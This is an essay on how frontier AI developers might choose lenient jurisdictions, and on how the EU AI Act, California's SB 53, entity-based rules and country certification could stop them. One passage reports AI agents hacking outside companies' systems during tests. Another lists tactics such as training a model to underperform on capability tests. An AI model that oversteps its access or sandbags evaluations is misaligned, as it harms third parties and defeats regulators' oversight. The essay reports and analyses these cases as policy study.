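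A related question arose in Getty Images' British copyright case against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. When Getty dropped its claim about training in Britain, it also dropped its claim about the images the model produces, and its database right claim fell too, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

Getty still argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into Britain. British law forbids dealing in an imported "article" if the dealer knew or should have known that making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty treated the model's weights as such an article (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

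The High Court rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the judge accepted that an article can be intangible, so weights could in principle be one. But Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of Getty's photographs, according to the law firm CMS, and Getty won only on a few trade mark points about watermarks in generated images.

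In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She said that the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other intangible articles (Tobitt 2025, Press Gazette). She also noted in her order that the court did not decide the training claim, which Getty had withdrawn (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

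Even a win on appeal might not help Getty much. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that weights enter Britain only when someone downloads the model. The web version runs on servers abroad, so British users receive pictures and Stability imports nothing. Stability could therefore withdraw the download and keep serving British users from abroad.

Copyright law applies where the copying takes place. Under a country-of-origin rule for safety, Britain would have supervised Stability's whole business, including training done abroad, because its managers were in London. For a domestic developer, the establishment test therefore reaches further than a law tied to the place of training.

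Britain has left the EU, so the judgment doesn't bind courts there, and the internal market clause excludes copyright anyway. The distinction between downloading and serving would still matter under the clause, because only the downloaded file might count as a good.

### The five developers compared

| Developer | Place the test picks | Whose law follows | What goes unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
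| American group with an Irish contracting subsidiary | Dublin, if people there do real work on the service; otherwise San Francisco | Irish law, with case-by-case action by host states; or the law of every member state | Training that no rule ties to the sale, unreleased models, and the security of the weights |
| European developer renting machines abroad | Its main office, such as Paris | The law of that state, including for training abroad | Whatever only a visit to a foreign data centre would reveal |
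| Chinese developer with no EU office | Nowhere in the EU | The law of every member state | Most of its activity, unless the company cooperates |
| Model sold through a cloud platform | A separate place for the app, the platform and the seller of the model | The laws of up to three member states | Faults in the model, which none of the three companies may be able to fix |
| Volunteers on scattered machines | The organisers' office, if they have one and run a business | The organisers' home state; otherwise each state for the people on its territory | The training run as a whole, if nobody organises it |

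## Which rules would reach developers wherever they settle?

If a law applies because a developer sells in a market or spends heavily on research, the developer gains little by moving to another country. The EU AI Act applies on the basis of sales, and for general-purpose models it has one supervisor for the whole Union. It blocks most ways of avoiding regulation by settling in a lenient state, but it is unclear how far it covers models that a developer never sells. Californian law covers those models better, largely because the laboratories are in California. Legislators could also fix a country-of-origin rule, though the result would look much like the AI Act.

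### The AI Act's market rule

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the provider is established inside or outside the Union. *Placing on the market* means making the model available there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free of charge. These definitions are in Article 3, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes.

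Whether the Act applies to Claude therefore does not depend on whether Anthropic's European service belongs to Dublin or San Francisco. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. That is probably the American parent, but the Irish company would have the same duties if it were the provider.

Every provider must document its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or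 learning that they will reach it, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for the authorities and answers their requests. It must resign and tell the AI Office if the provider breaks its obligations. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A representative can be a specialist firm with no other connection to the developer, so the developer can appoint one without staffing a European office. The choice of country also matters little, because the representative's location does not determine who supervises the model.

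Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise compliance with these duties, which it exercises through the AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market at that point. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer with a turnover of €40bn could be fined up to €1.2bn. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still prefers to start with technical discussions.

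Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

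### What the 2026 Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The AI Act treats a model, such as Claude, separately from an "AI system" built on it, such as the chatbot at Claude.ai. Exclusive supervision of models would be of limited use if 27 national authorities could each supervise the chatbots differently. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

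The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising a system if its model comes from another company in the same corporate group. Without this change, a group could have put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another and argued that national authorities should supervise the chatbot.

National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company built both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. National authorities also supervise companies that build on somebody else's model. For the Madrid homework app that runs on Claude, they would supervise the app and the AI Office would supervise the model. The AI Office could therefore question the people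 who can retrain Claude, which neither Spain nor Luxembourg could do under the e-Commerce Directive. But the heavier duties concern large-scale harm, and a few cases of bad dieting advice may not reach that level.

National authorities cannot enforce the Act themselves against a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. They can send the Office a reasoned request naming the provider, the facts and the provisions it may have broken. The Office must reply within four months and can refuse if it gives reasons. Portugal thus gets a deadline that the e-Commerce Directive does not set for a home state, but the AI Act gives it no power to intervene if the Office refuses.

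For systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. For obstruction, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €5.5m a day for the developer with €40bn in annual turnover. Its inspectors cannot enter premises outside the EU, such as a laboratory in San Francisco.

### Which routes to a lenient state this closes

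A developer that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Singapore keeps the same duties under the Act. Putting its European subsidiary in Valletta instead of Dublin changes neither the rules for its models nor who enforces them. Opening a new office, the move that defeated Italy's case against OpenAI, would not change the enforcer either, because the Act has no lead national authority for models.

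Moving servers or training runs abroad doesn't exempt a developer from the EU AI Act, which applies when the model reaches the European market. The Act also requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and under a recital this duty applies wherever they train. But *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that it is still unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. If it does not, a developer could comply with its policy and still train in a country with looser copyright rules.

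The Act does not replace national rules on matters outside it, such as a media regulator's order about harmful content, and those rules still have to pass the tests of the internal market clause. A developer can therefore still gain an advantage on these matters by choosing its home state, though much less than if the clause also governed model safety.

Central supervision also concentrates the risk of failure. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If it is slow or cautious, no authority in another member state can take over the way France did in the cookie cases. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but subject to the normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee a particular number of staff.

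### Models that never reach the market

Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas, uses it in San Francisco to write code, and never sells it. No customer in the EU receives it, so the EU AI Act does not apply under the plain words of Article 2(1)(a). Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release.

The Act may reach further than those words suggest. As the European Commission summarises recital 97, a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use in the Union. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. So if engineers in the company's Munich office use the unreleased model, the company may have placed it on the market. A developer can avoid this by restricting the model to staff outside the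 EU, but that would make its European engineers less productive.

Some duties also start before release. The developer must notify the Commission when training will cross the threshold, and Article 55 includes risks that come from a model's development. The Commission says these duties apply to models that the developer intends to put on the market. It also treats different stages of development as the same model, so the duties might cover an unreleased version of a model already on sale. They don't clearly cover a new model that the developer plans to keep to itself.

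AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during tests in 2026, and Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts unsure how far the EU's powers extended. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first test of enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported that lawyers were disputing the AI Act's reach while the AI Office looked into OpenAI and Anthropic.

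The Commission can argue that Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and that a model that breaks into a real company is operating in those conditions. The developers can answer that the Act's definition of such testing covers planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, not accidents during a simulation. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. This suggests that the company did not consider the incident clearly outside the law, though it may only have been cautious.

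### Leaving the market, or never really entering it

A market rule no longer applies to a developer that stops selling in that market. If a hypothetical developer spends €40m a year on compliance, withdrawing pays only if its European profits before that cost are below €40m. Frontier developers with large European sales have little reason to leave altogether, but they may withhold a product. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) predicts that some will delay features or keep them from European customers.

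The same expense can also push developers to apply European rules everywhere, because running a separate version of a model for one region takes a great deal of computing. Anthropic chose to add hidden markings to Claude's text worldwide and linked the decision to the AI Act, although Slaughter and May suggests that saving computing power may have mattered more. This is the reverse of a race to the bottom, but it happens only when a rule is cheaper to follow globally than in Europe alone.

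A model withdrawn from the EU market can still harm Europeans. A hacker abroad could use it to attack a hospital in Lisbon. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to AI systems outside the EU if people use their output in the Union, but Commission guidance on the transparency rules excludes incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use. Even if the Act applied, a hacker would be unlikely to comply.

A developer with no European assets has little to lose from a fine, because the developer, not its authorised representative, owes it. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model from the market, and European cloud companies would probably stop offering it, but copies of the weights already on people's computers would remain.

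### Staying in Europe but under fewer duties

A company can also stay on the market and try to reduce its duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* catalogues ways to do this that follow the letter of the Act but defeat its purpose. The paper was published in 2025, before most of the Act applied, so the tactics are mostly predictions supported by examples from other industries. In one example, Chrysler designed its PT Cruiser to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

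Some tactics aim to avoid the Act entirely. A company could run its AI outside the EU, have a person there read the output and make the decision that affects Europeans, and then argue that only the human decision reached the Union. This might work for screening job applications, but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

Others exploit the exemptions for scientific research and open-source software. A company could label commercial work as research, or publish weights under an open licence while holding back what people need to use them. Frontier developers gain little from the open-source exemption because it does not remove the duties on models with systemic risk. The research exemption is more useful to them while a model is still inside the company.

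The tactics most relevant to frontier developers concern the threshold for systemic risk. A developer might choose the tests on which its model looks least capable, or train the model to do badly on them. It might also train a large "teacher" model and use its answers to train a smaller "student", a method called distillation. According to Slaughter and May, Commission guidelines do not count the teacher's training towards the student's total. A developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations, keep it inside the company and sell a student trained with 5 × 10^24. The student would fall below the threshold, and the teacher might never reach the market.

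The Commission can close this gap by designating the student as a model with systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but it would have to notice the model first. The gap is also of limited benefit to a large developer, which usually wants to sell its best model and already has a safety team. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing an AI system into compliance, which is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Developers may care more about having to disclose their methods or delay a release.

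These tactics change what a company sells or how it describes its product, not where the company is. Under a country-of-origin rule, companies could still use all of them, and could also choose a lenient authority to judge their use.

### Whom the American state laws reach

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties fall on those that also had more than $500m in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. The definition does not depend on where the company is located or where it trains its models. California's authority over a company depends on the company's offices and customers there, and on the general limits on what a state may regulate.

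The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" wholly or partly in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it was set to take effect on 1 January 2027. Because either development or use in New York is enough, a Texas company with New York customers cannot avoid the law by keeping its engineers in Texas.

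SB 53 regulates developers' internal use of their models more extensively than the EU AI Act does. Large developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1m.

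The penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, but California's law covers an unreleased model in San Francisco, which the EU may not be able to reach. This is partly because several leading laboratories are in California, where the attorney general can take them to a local court. If a developer moved its laboratory and all its staff abroad and stopped selling in California, the state would have no practical way to enforce the law against it.

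### Can one state regulate beyond its borders?

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or excessively burden their trade, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Opponents of state AI laws argue that one state's rule for frontier models is in effect a national rule, because a developer trains one model for the whole country, and that Californians should not decide how engineers in Texas work.

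A state's rules on sales can reach AI developers based elsewhere, much as California's pork law reaches farmers in other states. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the farmers' challenge. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid merely because it controls business outside the state. Like the farmers, an AI developer could avoid a state's sales rules by choosing not to sell there.

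Despite this precedent, another court might weigh the burden of an AI law differently, because several justices thought the farmers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. A law that forced a developer to change its model for everyone would be easier to attack than one that required it to publish a safety plan. A state would have the weakest case for applying its law to the internal models of a company with no customers, office or training there, because the Court distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate outside transactions by people with no connection to the state.

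### Where federal pre-emption stands

Congress can end the argument by passing a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state statute, but in December 2025 President Trump signed one that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he directed his advisers in the same order to draft a pre-emption law for Congress.

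Congress was still considering its own measures in August 2026 and does not appear to have enacted a pre-emption law since, so SB 53 remains in force. According to Slaughter and May, the federal government recently set up a voluntary framework under which developers give it access to frontier models before release. Developers can decline to take part, so the framework is a poor substitute for a statute that covers internal use.

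Federal pre-emption would end arbitrage between American states, since moving from California to Texas would no longer change a developer's duties. The effect on safety depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law, the duties would apply to developers anywhere in the country and the constitutional objection would disappear. If Congress removed the state laws and added nothing, every developer would get the lenient regime without having to move.

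Pre-emption without a replacement would also affect Europeans, because under the AI Act they depend partly on American authorities to monitor what happens inside American laboratories. Neither the AI Office nor a country-of-origin rule could easily make up for the weaker supervision.

### Rules attached to the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A law would apply to companies whose spending on AI research and development passed a threshold, and would cover their conduct as a whole, including how they protect model weights and use their models internally.

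One argument for basing rules on company spending is that thresholds for training compute work poorly. Developers now improve models in many ways after the first training run, and a smaller model can overtake an older large one. A compute threshold for each model may therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Company spending is a steadier measure, and auditors already check it. A spending threshold would also spare small firms and academics, who could not spend enough to reach it.

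If the threshold were a billion dollars of spending a year, a developer could not stay under it by selling a distilled model and keeping the larger original private, because the cost of both would count. The company could still split its spending between subsidiaries or a joint venture, so the law would have to count spending across the whole group, as SB 53 does with revenue. The threshold could also miss a developer that builds capable models on a smaller budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works best alongside a rule that covers unusually capable models, whoever trains them.

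A spending threshold identifies the companies a law should cover but doesn't give any government power over them. The United States can apply such a law directly to American developers, whereas the EU would need a link to them, such as sales in Europe. It could require any group above the threshold that sells there to follow the duties worldwide, including in its laboratories. The EU's directive on corporate due diligence provides some precedent because it applies to foreign companies with enough turnover in the Union. The US government would probably object that the EU was regulating research in California, and a developer that left the European market would escape the duties.

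### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a different way to deal with lenient states in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. It would certify countries instead of companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them.

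A developer that moved to a lenient state would lose access to customers and perhaps to chips. The state would also risk losing the certificate that covers all its other AI companies, so it would have a reason to supervise newcomers properly. A country-of-origin rule gives the home state the opposite incentive, to be lenient. If the standards covered training and internal use, the home authority would have to supervise them even if the developer sold nothing abroad.

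There are precedents for judging whole countries. In 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight of its airlines fell short of international standards, and it barred Mexican airlines from adding US routes until it restored Mexico's rating in 2023. Also in 2021, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, put Malta on its list of countries under increased monitoring. It removed Malta a year later, after the country made changes. Small states respond to this pressure because they depend on outside markets.

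Limiting trade with uncertified countries may not constrain large states. An organisation that refused to certify the United States or China would cut its members off from most frontier AI, so it would be under great pressure to approve both. AI is also harder to trace than an aeroplane. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a washing machine, and few countries would want to stop trade in ordinary goods to check. Trade limits on models, cloud services and chips would be narrower but easier to enforce. The scheme would also have to survive challenges under world trade rules.

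### How to repair a country-of-origin rule

The least risky version of a country-of-origin rule for frontier developers would add five safeguards to the e-Commerce Directive's model.

The first would be a common minimum for testing, securing and reporting on frontier models, adopted by all the participating states. The Directive sets no minimum on most subjects, which lets a state attract companies by having no rules. Much of the AI Act could serve as the minimum, but it should also cover internal models. It would also have to specify whether developers need a licence, because Article 4 of the Directive prevents member states from requiring a licence that applies only to online services. Common rules take years to agree and amend, and stricter ones leave less for the home state's own law to decide.

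A real test of location would prevent a developer from choosing its supervisor by renting an office. The home state would be the one where staff can delay or withdraw a release in Europe and see test results without asking permission. This follows the data protection authorities' opinion that a headquarters counts only if it makes the decisions and can have them carried out. The developer would have to prove that its office met the test. Groups run entirely from California would fail unless they gave a European office real power, and some would give a Dublin director a veto they did not expect to be used. Authorities would need to examine past decisions to establish whether the power was real, which would take time and lead to disputes.

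A central supervisor could by default handle developers that failed the test, which should not end up with no home state or 27 of them. It could also directly supervise the largest developers that passed. This would address the problem seen in the Irish data protection cases and in Malta's crypto licensing, where companies chose their supervisor by choosing where to put their office. Similarly, the European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's significant banks, with national officials on its teams, and charges the banks fees. Such fees could pay for more than 36 evaluators. But a single supervisor's mistakes can affect the whole Union, and an authority that depends on a few companies for its income may become too close to them.

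Host states would need a way to act when the responsible supervisor did not. They could ask it to investigate and get an answer within a fixed time, perhaps one month instead of the four under the Omnibus. In an emergency, they could order a temporary halt that ended after three months unless the central supervisor confirmed it. Unlike a derogation under the Directive, this order could cover several developers with the same fault. Norway's temporary ban on Meta's targeted advertising shows that such a power can work. But governments might use it for political ends, as Hungary might have done with television, so the central supervisor should be able to cancel an order early.

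Finally, a developer should not be able to change its supervisor while a case is under way. The authority that sent formal charges would keep the case until its final decision, and the new home authority would receive the file and could comment. Under this rule, OpenAI's move to Ireland would not have been a ground for challenging the Italian fine, though other grounds would have remained. A company new to Europe might have to finish several old cases, and authorities might hurry to send charges before it arrived. A deadline for the final decision, perhaps twelve months, would limit both problems, although a company might try to delay the case until the deadline passed.

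With all five parts in place, a developer would gain little by choosing a lenient home state. It would still be protected from national rules that go beyond the common minimum, and it would deal with a single authority on everyday matters. Smaller companies that sell across the EU would value this most, since complying with 27 sets of national rules costs them proportionately more. Frontier developers can afford the lawyers, so the case for giving them the same protection is weaker.

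### Comparing the designs

| Design | Does moving pay? | Can authorities find the developer? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-of-origin rule copied from the e-Commerce Directive | Yes, if the states' laws or supervisors differ | Usually, but the answer is uncertain for a foreign parent with an EU subsidiary | No, unless the home state adds its own duties |
| EU AI Act | Not while the developer sells in the EU | Yes, through sales and a representative, but fines may be hard to collect | Uncertain |
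| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if the developer gives up its link with the state | Yes, for the laboratories and sellers there | Yes under SB 53, mainly through planning and reporting duties |
| Rules attached to company spending | Not if they also follow sales | Yes for large groups, less reliably for cheap developers | Yes |
| Certification of countries with trade limits | No, if large states also enforce it | The certified state has to find it | Yes, if the standards include it |
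| Repaired country-of-origin rule | Little, apart from national rules above the minimum | Yes, with a central supervisor as the default | Yes on paper, but foreign laboratories remain out of reach |

The EU could combine the AI Act with a spending threshold without waiting for an international organisation. It could amend the Act so that a group selling any frontier model in Europe must also assess its unreleased models and report serious incidents involving them. The group's interest in the European market would then give the AI Office leverage over its laboratory, though inspecting the laboratory would still require help from the government of the host country.
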